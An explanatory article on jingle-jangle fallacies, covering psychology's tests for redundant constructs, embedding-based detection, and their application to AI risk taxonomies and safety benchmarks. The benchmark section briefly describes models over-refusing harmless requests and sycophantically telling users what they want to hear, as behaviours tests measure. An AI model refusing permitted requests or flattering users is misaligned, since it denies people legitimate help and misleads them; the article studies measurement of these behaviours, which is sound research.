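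For example, two studies might both estimate a correlation of 0.84, one with 250 respondents and the other with 1,000. The spread of the estimates in Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, with three good questions per construct, suggests an upper limit of about 0.91 for the smaller study and about 0.87 for the larger one. The problem would count as moderate in the smaller study and marginal in the larger one. This is sensible, since a small study should not be enough to show that two highly correlated constructs are distinct.

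The cutoffs are conventions. Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers almost always treat correlations above 0.9 as a problem and rarely worry about those below 0.8, but disagree about those in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a correlation of 0.83, while Credé and colleagues criticized grit as redundant at 0.84. Rönkkö and Cho argue that no simulation can find the right cutoff and that each field has to agree on one.

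Factor models also give inaccurate estimates when a question measures both constructs but the researcher assigns it to only one. In the simulations, the average estimate rose from 0.70 to 0.82 when one in every three questions was of this kind. Researchers can correct this by letting the question depend on both factors or by rewriting it.

### Why a high correlation does not prove identity

Two things can be different even if they almost always occur together. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which may correlate above 0.99 in the population. Sex is a property of the body, gender identity is a psychological attribute, and they have different causes and consequences. A researcher who merged them because of the correlation could not study the people for whom they differ.

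Sometimes two constructs are correlated only in the sample. In a study of blond men and dark-haired women, hair color and gender would be perfectly correlated, although they are almost unrelated among people in general. No statistical test on that sample could separate them, but a test on a sample that also included dark-haired men and blond women could.

Respondents may also miss a real distinction. Bowling and colleagues compare questions from measures of transformational, servant and ethical leadership. One asks whether a supervisor considers the ethical consequences of decisions, another whether the supervisor holds employees to high ethical standards, and the third whether the supervisor sets an ethical example. A supervisor could do one of these without the others, but employees may answer all three from a general impression of the supervisor's ethics. A high correlation would then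 show that employee questionnaires cannot separate the behaviors, though someone who observed the supervisors directly might be able to.

A low correlation doesn't prove that two constructs are different, either. Rönkkö and Cho imagine one thermometer that works only above freezing and another that works only below it, each showing zero outside its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings would correlate at only about 0.45. They compare this with happiness and sadness, which some psychologists see as opposite ends of one mood scale.

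When the correlation between two constructs is unexpectedly high, Rönkkö and Cho advise first checking whether the definitions overlap, using the guidance of Shaffer and colleagues. If they do, the researcher should consider dropping one construct. Otherwise, the researcher should check the factor model and then the sample.

### Does the second construct predict anything new?

A more practical test is incremental prediction, which asks whether a new construct improves the prediction of some outcome when the older construct is already in the equation. With two predictors, the share of variation in the outcome that they explain together is

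R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each predictor with the outcome and r₁₂ is the correlation between the predictors. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates at 0.25 with job performance and grit at 0.22, and that they correlate with each other at 0.66. Conscientiousness alone explains 6.25% of the variation in performance, and both together explain about 6.8%. Only the 0.66 comes from real data here, but the example shows how little a strongly overlapping construct can add even if its own correlation with the outcome looks respectable.

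A second questionnaire can slightly improve prediction even when it measures the same construct as the first. If two questionnaires measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.75, they correlate at 0.75. If each also correlates at 0.30 with performance, one alone explains 9% of the variation in performance and both together explain about 10.3%. The gain comes only from combining two imperfect measurements, which reduces measurement error. Researchers who test incremental prediction can therefore miss a jangle unless they correct for measurement error, as Bowling and colleagues require.

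The result also depends on which outcome researchers try to predict. Adding engagement scores to burnout scores might barely improve predictions of sick leave, but improve predictions of who volunteers for new projects more. If the new construct adds nothing for one outcome, that is weak evidence of redundancy. The test is convincing only once the researcher has tried the outcomes that, according to the theory, the new construct should predict better.

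### Comparing whole networks

Psychologists can also compare how two constructs relate to other variables (their nomological networks). In research on workplace mistreatment, for example, Bowling and colleagues report that bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict have negative correlations of similar size with job satisfaction, psychological well-being and physical well-being. The questionnaires also overlap, with questions about social isolation appearing in measures of abusive supervision, bullying, incivility, ostracism and social undermining.

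To judge such cases, Katherine Lawson and Richard Robins published a guideline in 2021 with ten criteria. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline for the evaluation of jingle and* *jangle fallacies*, summarises and extends it. The criteria cover:

- how similar the definitions are
- how similar the expected and the observed networks are (two criteria)
- how strongly the measures correlate, and whether their questions form one factor or two
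- whether each construct improves predictions made with the other
- whether the constructs develop in the same way, have a common cause, or cause one another (three criteria)
- whether one is a passing state and the other a lasting trait of the same kind

Lawson and Robins recommend basing an overall judgement on all ten criteria. Because the criteria can give conflicting results, they rate the evidence for a fallacy as weak, moderate or strong rather than giving a yes or no answer. They call constructs that are closely related but not identical "sibling constructs".

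For the observed networks, they recommend the double-entry intraclass correlation. The researcher lists construct X's correlations with a set of other variables in one column and construct Y's correlations with the same variables in a second column. The researcher then lists every pair again with its two values swapped and correlates the two doubled columns.

The doubling makes the result depend on the size of the correlations as well as their order. Suppose X correlates at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 with three outcomes, and Y at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00. An ordinary correlation between the two lists is 1, because both fall in equal steps. The double-entry version is −0.54, because X correlates much more strongly than Y with every outcome.

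Lawson and Robins take 0.60 or more as a sign that the networks are equivalent. Blötner objects that pairs can reach 0.60 too easily, for instance when all the measures are self-reports or all the outcomes are antisocial. Earlier studies of jangles used a threshold of about 0.90.

In Blötner's extension, the researcher breaks each construct down into its theoretical elements and predicts, before collecting data, which outcomes should be more strongly related to one construct than to the other. Predicting that both will correlate positively with an outcome isn't enough, since that would be true of many pairs of constructs. Blötner and Andreas Mokros had used this approach in 2023 on everyday sadism and subclinical psychopathy (psychopathic traits in the general population). Violence and dominance are central to the definition of sadism but are only two of many features of psychopathy, so they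 predicted that sadism would be more strongly related to violence and dominance than psychopathy would. The correlations were similar, which suggested a jangle, and later studies supported that conclusion.

Blötner then sets the threshold for the whole network from the number of differences:

threshold = 1 − d / t

where t is the number of outcomes and d the number for which the two constructs have significantly different correlations. With 20 outcomes and 5 differences, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If the double-entry correlation is above 0.75, and preferably its whole confidence interval, Blötner concludes that there is a strong jangle.

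The formula is easy to use, but the more differences a researcher finds, the lower the threshold becomes, so the pair needs less similarity to count as a jangle. Differences also reduce the double-entry correlation itself, which may or may not offset the lower threshold. Blötner calls the formula simple, invites others to refine it, and warns that a very high or very low threshold should raise doubts about the choice of outcomes. The advice to predict specific differences in advance seems more valuable than the threshold.

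Finding those differences takes large samples. Blötner calculates that if the two constructs correlate at 0.40 with each other, and at 0.10 and 0.20 with an outcome, 500 people are too few to detect the difference reliably and 950 are enough. In a small study, a real difference may fail to reach significance, and the researcher may wrongly report a jangle. In a very large study, even correlations of 0.10 and 0.12 can differ significantly, although the difference is too small to matter.

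Measurement error matters less here than in the other tests. In Blötner's simulation of 10,000 pairs of networks with reliabilities of 0.70 or more, correcting for error changed the double-entry correlation by at most about 0.02 in 95% of cases.

### What each test needs

Most of these tests can detect either fallacy, depending on whether the researcher compares measures with different names or measures with the same name. But psychologists mostly test for jangles, because the question usually comes up when someone proposes a new name.

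| Test | Data needed | Fallacy it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | Scores on both measures from the same people, and the reliability of each | Both, but a shared method can look like a jangle |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | At least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods in the same people (three constructs to compare patterns) | Both |
| Heterotrait-monotrait ratio | Answers to every question, with several questions per construct | Mainly jangle |
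| One factor against two | The same, with a larger sample | Both, if the model assigns the questions correctly |
| Incremental prediction | Both measures and at least one relevant outcome | Mainly jangle |
| Network comparison | Correlations of both measures with a broad set of outcomes | Both |

Only the network comparison can use published correlations from separate studies, as long as the studies measured the same outcomes in similar people. Blötner's test of individual differences usually requires the same respondents to complete both measures. Comparing the wording of questions by computer requires no respondents, but it shows only that two texts are similar.

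### What psychology did about its surplus

Personality research has had the clearest success in merging overlapping constructs. By the mid-twentieth century, researchers had introduced many overlapping traits, and over several decades they reduced them to five broad ones, known as the Big Five. Bowling and colleagues list ten earlier labels that became part of conscientiousness, among them "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence" and "self-control". In 1991 a meta-analysis found that conscientiousness was related to performance in every type of job it covered, which helped establish the Big Five among psychologists who study work. New names still appeared afterward, such as grit, which Duckworth and colleagues introduced in 2007.

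Research on mistreatment at work, by contrast, accumulated overlapping constructs. "Interpersonal conflict" was the main construct until the late 1990s. Researchers then added incivility in 1999, abusive supervision in 2000, social undermining in 2002 and ostracism in 2008. Some of the additions were useful. Abusive supervision, for example, led researchers to compare mistreatment by supervisors with mistreatment by peers. Reviews in 2011 and 2015, the second co-written by Bowling, documented the overlap. More than a decade after the 2011 review, researchers had done little to reduce it, although factor analysis and the other tools were available. Bowling and colleagues suspect that incentives are the reason. A new construct can bring hundreds or thousands of citations, while a paper showing that two constructs are the same may offend colleagues who built careers on them, and prestigious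 journals seldom publish replications.

Recent proposals therefore aim to change what journals accept. One is the SOBER guidelines (Standardisation Of BEhavior Research) from Elson and colleagues. Researchers who create a measure would have to show in a separate sample that it is not redundant or that it improves prediction. Those who use an existing measure would have to show that they followed its published procedure and justify any changes. They would also have to publish every question and fix their scoring rules in advance. Elson and colleagues also want an open repository of the procedures, scoring rules and population norms for widely used measures, so that researchers can find an existing test before writing another.

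Bowling and colleagues go further and call for a temporary moratorium on new constructs in their field until journals adopt specific criteria. They offer a checklist as a starting point. Authors would compare a new construct with several existing ones, treat corrected correlations of 0.85 or more as a warning, and test whether the construct adds to prediction. They would also collect data at two points in time to account for all the main kinds of measurement error. A researcher could meet every requirement and still propose an unnecessary construct by leaving out the existing construct that it duplicates. Bowling and colleagues name this omission as a reason why early tests often look favorable.

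So far the surplus has not shrunk. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases covering about 30 years. They found thousands of new constructs and measures every year, growing fragmentation, and no movement towards common standards. Bowling and colleagues, drawing on an earlier version of the same research, report that the number of constructs in industrial and organizational psychology has more than doubled since 2013.

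These figures count names and how often researchers use them, so we can't tell from them how many of the new constructs are redundant. They also come too early to judge the SOBER guidelines of 2023, let alone the moratorium. But psychologists have had a test for redundancy, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, since 1959, and it did not stop the growth while researchers could publish a new construct without using it.

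## Can duplicate categories be found from their wording?

Unlike most of psychology's tests for duplicate constructs, a comparison of wording can be done without collecting people's answers. Researchers compare the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent them. This gives a list of suspected duplicates, which is useful only if texts with similar embeddings tend to describe the same construct.

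### How wording becomes a similarity score

Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, explain the technique with two statements from a questionnaire on extraversion. One is "I am the life of the party", and the other is about talking to many different people at parties. Their model turns each statement into 4,096 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The two statements mean similar things, so their arrows point in similar directions. The usual way to measure this is cosine similarity:

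cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two arrows' coordinates pair by pair and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. For example, with only two coordinates, the arrows (3, 1) and (2, 2) have a similarity of (3 × 2 + 1 × 2) / (√10 × √8) = 8 / 8.94 = 0.89. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

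In practice, even unrelated statements score well above 0 because all sentences have some features in common, and how far above depends on the model. In Yanitski and Westbury's analysis of a Big Five questionnaire, statements about different traits had a similarity of about 0.57. A score of 0.6 may therefore indicate a close match with one model but be little higher than the score for unrelated statements with another.

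### A search for jingles and jangles in personality research

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) applied embeddings to the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of personality questionnaires. The pool contains 4,452 statements and 459 scales, each a set of statements that together measure one construct. The scales have 277 different construct labels.

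They further trained a general language model on 200,000 pairs of personality statements, using data on how people had answered them. They then embedded every statement, averaged the embeddings within each scale to represent its contents, and embedded each scale's label separately. This gave two similarities for every pair of scales, one between their labels and one between their contents.

Before looking for fallacies, Wulff and Mata checked the embeddings against people's answers. The predicted correlations between scales had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones when the scales' statements were in the model's training data, and about 0.63 when they were not. The lower figure better indicates how the method would do on new material, and it means the predictions account for about 40% of the variation in the real correlations. Wulff and Mata ignored the sign of the correlations, so a scale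 for calmness and one for anxiety would count as closely related.

They then had to decide how similar two scales must be to count as the same, and how dissimilar to count as different. They reasoned from the number of constructs that the collection might plausibly contain. If there were only five, all equally common, one pair of scales in five would measure the same construct and the other 80% would measure different ones. They therefore treated the least similar 80% of pairs as different. If there were 100 constructs, one pair in 100 would match, so they treated the most similar 1% as the same. In their data, these percentages gave the following thresholds:

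| | Different | Same |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 0.37 or below | 0.64 or above |
| Labels | 0.25 or below | 0.50 or above |

A pair of scales is a jingle candidate if its labels count as the same but its contents count as different, and a jangle candidate if the reverse is true. Wulff and Mata found 340 jingle candidates and 164 jangle candidates among the 105,111 possible pairs. If labels were unrelated to contents, the thresholds for same and different would produce roughly 840 of each, so the labels carry information about the contents.

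The totals are a poor measure of how serious the problem is. Wulff and Mata describe their thresholds as arbitrary but principled, and *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) criticizes them as "largely arbitrary". With other thresholds, the number of candidates changed but the proportion of jingles to jangles stayed similar. Because the thresholds are percentages, some pairs will always count as "the same", even in a collection where every scale measures something different.

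Only 5.9% of the jingle candidates, or about 20 pairs, are scales for the same construct in different questionnaires. One such pair is two "orderliness" scales with a content similarity of 0.30, one about tidiness ("leave a mess in my room") and the other about routine ("dislike routine"). Most of the others have labels that are only near-synonyms. "Friendliness" and "amiability", for example, have a label similarity of 0.66, but one scale is about bad moods and the other about warming up to people. These pairs are not jingles in Thorndike's strict sense of one name for two things, though a reader could still assume that both scales measure the same thing.

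In half of the jangle candidates, the two scales share at least four statements. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale share seven, including "follow a schedule". A researcher could find such pairs without a language model by searching for identical statements. Embeddings are more useful for pairs with little or no text in common, such as a "happiness" scale that includes "feel comfortable with myself" and a "forcefulness" scale that includes "am very pleased with myself".

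### Broad labels create jingles and narrow labels create jangles

Renaming categories to remove one fallacy tends to create the other. If an AI risk taxonomy puts phishing emails, cloned-voice calls and political propaganda under one label, "deception", readers can't mistake two names for two different risks, but they may assume that a safeguard against phishing also works against propaganda. If the taxonomy instead uses "phishing", "impersonation" and "social engineering", each label is more precise, but a fraudulent email in the name of someone's employer fits all three.

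Wulff and Mata measured this trade-off by relabeling the personality scales. One algorithm grouped the scales by their contents, and a second assigned existing labels to the groups so that labels and contents matched as closely as possible. The researchers repeated this for different numbers of groups and counted the remaining candidates each time.

| Labeling | Jingle candidates | Jangle candidates | Total |
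|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 277 labels | 340 | 164 | 504 |
| 150 groups | 136 | 18 | 154 |
| 68 groups | 215 | 13 | 228 |

With this algorithm, 150 groups gave the fewest candidates. Using 68 broader groups removed another five jangles but added 79 jingles. Wulff and Mata consider the 68 groups the best compromise because they need less than half as many labels while adding a few dozen candidates.

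They report that this solution has 58% fewer fallacies than the original labels. Their article gives the original total as 504 where it describes the search and 540 where it evaluates the new labels. The 58% reduction matches a total of 540, but it would be 55% if the total were 504.

Both percentages overstate the evidence for the new labels. Wulff and Mata used the same embeddings to form the groups and to count the remaining fallacies, which partly ensured a low count. A stronger test would be whether the regrouped scales predict people's behavior better than the old ones, which they leave to future work. The matching was also imperfect, since 84 of the 459 scales got a label that was not among the five closest to their contents, compared with 215 under the original labels.

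### Shared words or shared constructs?

The main objection to the method is that embeddings may find shared vocabulary rather than shared constructs. *What are we really measuring?* uses the term "semantic confound" for scores that reflect regularities of language instead of the psychological attribute they are supposed to reflect. The idea goes back at least to *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014), which studied surveys on leadership and motivation at work. The similarity in meaning between the questions was enough to explain 60–86% of the variation in the patterns of people's answers.

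Embeddings and answers may agree because the questions describe real constructs well, so that the questions' meanings and people's attitudes have the same structure. They may also agree because people give similar answers to similar sentences, whatever their attitudes. If the second explanation is right, this agreement is weak evidence about constructs, since both embeddings and answers follow the wording. That would also weaken Wulff and Mata's validation.

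Wording does not always have such a strong influence. Yanitski and Westbury note that the early methods of Arnulf and colleagues predicted almost nothing about answers to a five-factor personality questionnaire, although newer embeddings have recovered part of the structure of such questionnaires. *What are we really measuring?* also accepts that a questionnaire can be valid even if its wording predicts the answers. It objects to scales that predict nothing beyond what their wording already predicts.

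Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, shows that a structure based on wording alone can look convincing. Lin used language models to score how closely people's speech in clinical interviews matched 25 statements about depression and post-traumatic stress, and calculated which statements tended to score high together. The participants had also rated the statements themselves. In the first sample of 189 people, the pattern from speech correlated at 0.42 with the pattern in their own ratings, but at 0.68 with the similarity of the statements' wording. After Lin adjusted for wording, the 0.42 fell to 0.03. The patterns from speech and ratings still agreed when Lin matched participants with other people's ratings. The study had only enough participants to detect a strong relation beyond wording, so a moderate one remains possible.

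Embeddings are also bad at recognizing opposites. Lin compared a sentence with a positive statement about the therapist-client relationship and with the reverse of that statement. The cosine similarities were 0.68 and 0.71, so the embeddings hardly distinguished the two. Lin also used an entailment model, which scores whether one sentence contradicts or implies another on a scale from −1 to 1. It gave 0.09 for the positive statement and −0.99 for its reverse.

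The same weakness could matter for AI risks. One taxonomy might list "answers dangerous medical questions" and another "refuses legitimate medical questions". These categories share much of their wording but describe opposite failures, and a developer who reduces one may increase the other.

Embeddings can also miss real connections. *SEMbeddings* points out that language models cannot directly detect the social, environmental or genetic reasons answers go together. Yanitski and Westbury describe research by Kojima and colleagues (2026) on 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical symptoms belonged together in patients' answers but not in the wording, perhaps because they have a common bodily cause. False matches occur too. *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* found that embeddings exaggerated the similarity between questions and could merge neighboring ideas that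 people keep apart.

Wulff and Mata accept much of this criticism in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*. They warn that similar texts can describe different constructs, such as a person's feeling of stress and the body's hormonal response to it. They argue that language models should inform debate among experts, not replace it. The models reflect biases in their training data, and decisions about which constructs to keep depend partly on the priorities of whoever makes them.

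This works well for false matches, since an expert can read the two scales and reject the candidate. It does less for the duplicates that embeddings miss, because the expert never sees them on the list. Experts could read every pair instead, but that is impractical for 100,000 pairs. People are also not always the best judges of which statements go together, as *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* reports.

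### Trying the method on four AI risk categories

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a jingle-jangle audit of AI risk taxonomies using this method. The method is simple to adapt because category names would replace the scale labels, and definitions or test prompts would replace the questionnaire statements.

Category names can mislead someone looking for duplicates. *Lost in Localization* (2025) matches the categories of 11 guardrails, which are filters that block harmful requests and answers, to those of RabakBench, a multilingual safety benchmark. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS both have a category called "Hate", but Azure's corresponds to hate and insults in RabakBench, while AWS's corresponds only to hate, because AWS has a separate category for insults. Google's "Dangerous Content" and AWS's "Misconduct" both correspond to RabakBench's "Misconduct".

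A researcher would embed the four names, then embed either each provider's definition or a set of prompts for each category, averaging the prompt embeddings. The table applies Wulff and Mata's thresholds to the two interesting pairs. The label similarity of 1.00 is certain because the names are identical, but the other figures are invented.

| Pair | Labels | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
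| Azure "Hate" and AWS "Hate" | 1.00 | 0.80 | No candidate |
| Google "Dangerous Content" and AWS "Misconduct" | 0.22 | 0.70 | Jangle candidate |

The method would probably miss the difference between the two "Hate" categories, because Azure's contains everything in AWS's and their contents are therefore similar. But an insult about someone's haircut counts as hate under Azure's scheme and not under AWS's, so a buyer who compares how much hate the two filters catch will be misled. The method works best when categories with similar names have almost nothing in common, so it would be more likely to catch the jingle between "malicious use" in the survey by Wang and colleagues and "Malicious actors and misuse" in the AI Risk Repository.

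An entailment model might do better than cosine similarity at detecting when one category is part of another. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which category contains the other. An entailment model can estimate whether every case of AWS "Hate" is a case of Azure "Hate", and then whether the reverse is true. Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI risk definitions.

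An expert would still have to check the second pair. RabakBench had to fit many guardrails into a few categories, so two categories that it grouped together may be only roughly alike.

### What would have to change for AI risks

A researcher would have to calculate new thresholds from AI texts. Wulff and Mata's minimum for "the same" contents, 0.64, is only slightly above the 0.57 that Yanitski and Westbury found with another model for statements about different traits. The Repository's 7 domains and 24 subdomains could replace the range of 5 to 100 constructs. By the same reasoning, the least similar 86% of pairs would count as different and the most similar 4% as the same. This assumes equally large groups, but the Repository's differ in size.

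Definitions of AI risks also resemble one another because nearly all of them mention AI systems, users and harm. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) offers a way to correct for this. To match topics in *Wall Street Journal* articles to the Repository's subdomains, it compares each topic with random sets of equally common words, and counts a match only to the extent that the topic is more similar to the subdomain than the random sets are. This removes the effect of general vocabulary, but not of a specific word such as "manipulation", which the Repository uses in two senses.

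Test prompts show more directly what a category covers in practice, but they also differ in style. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, embedded the prompts of five safety benchmarks and found six groups, including self-harm, privacy and illegal weapons. The groups were moderately distinct, with a score of 0.47, where 1 means perfect separation. The median prompt length was between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks and more than 700 in the other two. Two benchmarks could therefore look different even if they test the same risk, because one uses short questions and the other uses long stories.

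Averaging the prompts loses information too. *HarmProfile* (2026) embedded harmful texts that language models had written in 15 categories. Texts about hate and privacy formed tight clusters, while those about fraud and other illegal activity were more spread out and partly overlapped. An average represents a tight category fairly well, but for a broad category such as fraud, it may lie between several kinds of fraud and resemble none of them.

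### How researchers have grouped AI risks so far

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full audit in *PsychoSafe*, where they looked for risks for which a chatbot's refusal should include psychological support. They collected the most detailed category labels from 16 safety benchmarks, added those of three well-known taxonomies, and clustered the embeddings of the labels. They tried 672 combinations of settings and favored those that gave about 15 to 20 groups, in line with existing taxonomies, so the final count of 17 does not show how many different risks there are.

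Some of the groups are recognizable risks, such as "Suicide and Selfharm" and "Terrorism". Others, such as "Harm", "Illegal" and "Advice", may contain categories that share little except a word. The group names are only suggestive evidence of this, because Barmina and colleagues generated them automatically from the most distinctive words in each group's labels. They also embedded only the labels, which is a more serious limitation for an audit. Identical labels always get the same embedding, whatever their definitions, so this procedure cannot find a jingle, where two categories share a label but differ in meaning.

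Merging categories by their names can leave errors in the data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine safety datasets and merges, for example, "violence and physical harm" with "violence, aiding and abetting". These categories don't fully match, because a person can also aid and abet a theft. Transferring the old labels directly would have introduced such mismatches, so the project had several models relabel all the examples, and people settled the disagreements.

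Language models can also create jangles, or different labels for the same risk. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a model generated its own labels for the AI risks described in passages from companies' annual reports. It produced 107 different labels for 96 passages, including "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk", and people then reduced them to eight themes by hand. Researchers who used embeddings also made the final decisions themselves. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), software clustered risks that users had reported, and the co-authors discussed the themes until they agreed.

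None of these projects tested whether embeddings can find duplicate risks that people have already identified. A researcher could build such a test from the *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), for example, which defines each of its risks and lists related ones in other popular taxonomies. The researcher could hide those links, rank all possible pairs by similarity, and count how many hidden links appear near the top. The test should also include pairs that look alike but that experts consider different, such as a hazard and the harm it causes. Otherwise, a program that only recognized shared vocabulary could pass.

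## Do AI safety tests with the same label measure the same thing?

Wording can only suggest that two risk categories are duplicates. If both categories have tests, researchers can give the tests to the same AI models and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. Psychologists compare questionnaires in the same way, by giving them to the same people. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this with AI benchmarks, and in both, models often ranked differently on tests with the same safety label.

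In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 35% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others for similar attributes, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested, including that of "harmlessness".

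On 46 articles that two reviewers coded, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the percentages describe benchmarks in general and may not hold for safety tests. They still suggest that two benchmarks can share a label for years before anyone checks whether their results agree.

### How Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks

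*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest open one had 685 billion.

Desai and colleagues first had to decide which benchmarks share a label, because benchmark authors use different words for what they measure. For each benchmark, they copied the phrase its authors used. They kept the categories of an earlier benchmark collection, HELM, for the benchmarks it had already sorted, and grouped the rest themselves. For example, they labeled a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a test of "content safety" as "safety detection". This produced four capability labels and seven safety labels: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics,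 privacy and unsafe behavior.

Weak agreement between benchmarks with the same label can therefore come from how they were grouped rather than from the benchmarks themselves. For example, "Unsafe behavior" combines a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons with a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. There is little reason to expect the results of these two tests to agree. The bias label is closer to the authors' own wording, since nearly all of them wrote about bias, fairness or discrimination.

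Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model had followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these called for a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. HELM had classed this kind of test as reasoning, but those 52 questions didn't measure it.

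For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

They also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks where each answer counts as right or wrong. For this they used a formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

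A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one point higher. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula once with a single ability score per model and once with a separate score for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If separate scores predict better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

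They measured the formula's accuracy by how often it assigns a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Weak agreement on refusal, safety detection and bias

Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed much more closely than benchmarks with the same safety label, with an average rank correlation 0.29 higher. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, correlations varied widely, and many were near or below zero. The individual answers showed the same pattern. Using separate ability scores improved prediction by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label.

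Bias benchmarks show how jingles, in which tests share a label but measure different things, can arise. In one test, from a collection called DecodingTrust, a model is given facts about a person and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000. It scores worse if its predictions differ between racial groups or between men and women. Another benchmark rewards models for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. Both papers describe their subject as "fairness", yet a model that never distinguished between groups would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

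Part of the disagreement may also come from how Desai and colleagues ran the tests. Their list of instructions to the models shows that, on the test that rewards appropriate differences, they told models to answer as if nobody had revealed any protected characteristics. That may have suppressed the behavior the test was meant to measure.

The "safety detection" label covers only three benchmarks. One tests whether models recognize online comments rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, while the other two cover unsafe content more broadly. The first was originally described as a test of "toxicity", so the jingle (one label for different things) arose only when someone else classified it as "safety detection".

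Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Safety may have several parts, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. But a buyer who sees a high score on one refusal benchmark can't assume the model would do well on another.

The problem persists in newer models. When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, the gap in agreement between capability and safety labels was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

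### Reasoning and knowledge look like a jangle

By contrast, capability benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", correlated about as strongly as those with the same label. Summarization was the only exception. These results give little support for counting an AI company's reported progress on reasoning and on knowledge as two separate achievements.

The analysis of individual answers supports the same conclusion. Using a separate ability score for each benchmark improved prediction by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. A single shared score therefore suited the pair with the same label slightly less well than the pair with different labels.

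This sample is not enough to conclude that reasoning and knowledge are the same construct. A model with half a billion parameters does worse at nearly everything than one a thousand times larger, so almost any two capability tests will correlate highly across such a range of sizes. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. A comparison of models of similar size might show a difference between reasoning and knowledge.

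### Refusal and over-refusal do separate

Refusal benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks count how often it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark.

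Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate ability scores for the two labels improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other combination of labels. Three of the benchmarks contribute both a refusal score and an over-refusal score, and the same language model judged the answers for both. The two sets of scores differ despite this shared method, which is good evidence that the labels are not two names for the same thing.

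The figure of 0.062 may exaggerate how different the two are. The version of the formula with one ability score assumes that a model good at one test is also good at the other, so it fits badly when two scores move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behavior scores for this reason when comparing them with capability scores, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal. A single trait, general caution, could therefore explain part of both scores. Even so, neither score could replace the other, because a correlation of −0.42 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

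### Format sometimes matters more than the label

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate partly because the benchmarks share a method, as can scores on self-report questionnaires. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some compare a written answer with a correct one, and some have a language model judge a longer response.

Desai and colleagues found that a shared format was a better predictor than a shared label of how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation at all.

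This second result is weaker than it looks because format and label nearly coincide for the refusal benchmarks. All but one of them use a language-model judge, and no other benchmarks in the comparison do. The comparison therefore depends largely on the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, which correlate anyway, and on the one refusal benchmark that uses multiple choice. That benchmark did behave more like a reasoning test, with a correlation of 0.50 with a set of law-school admission questions.

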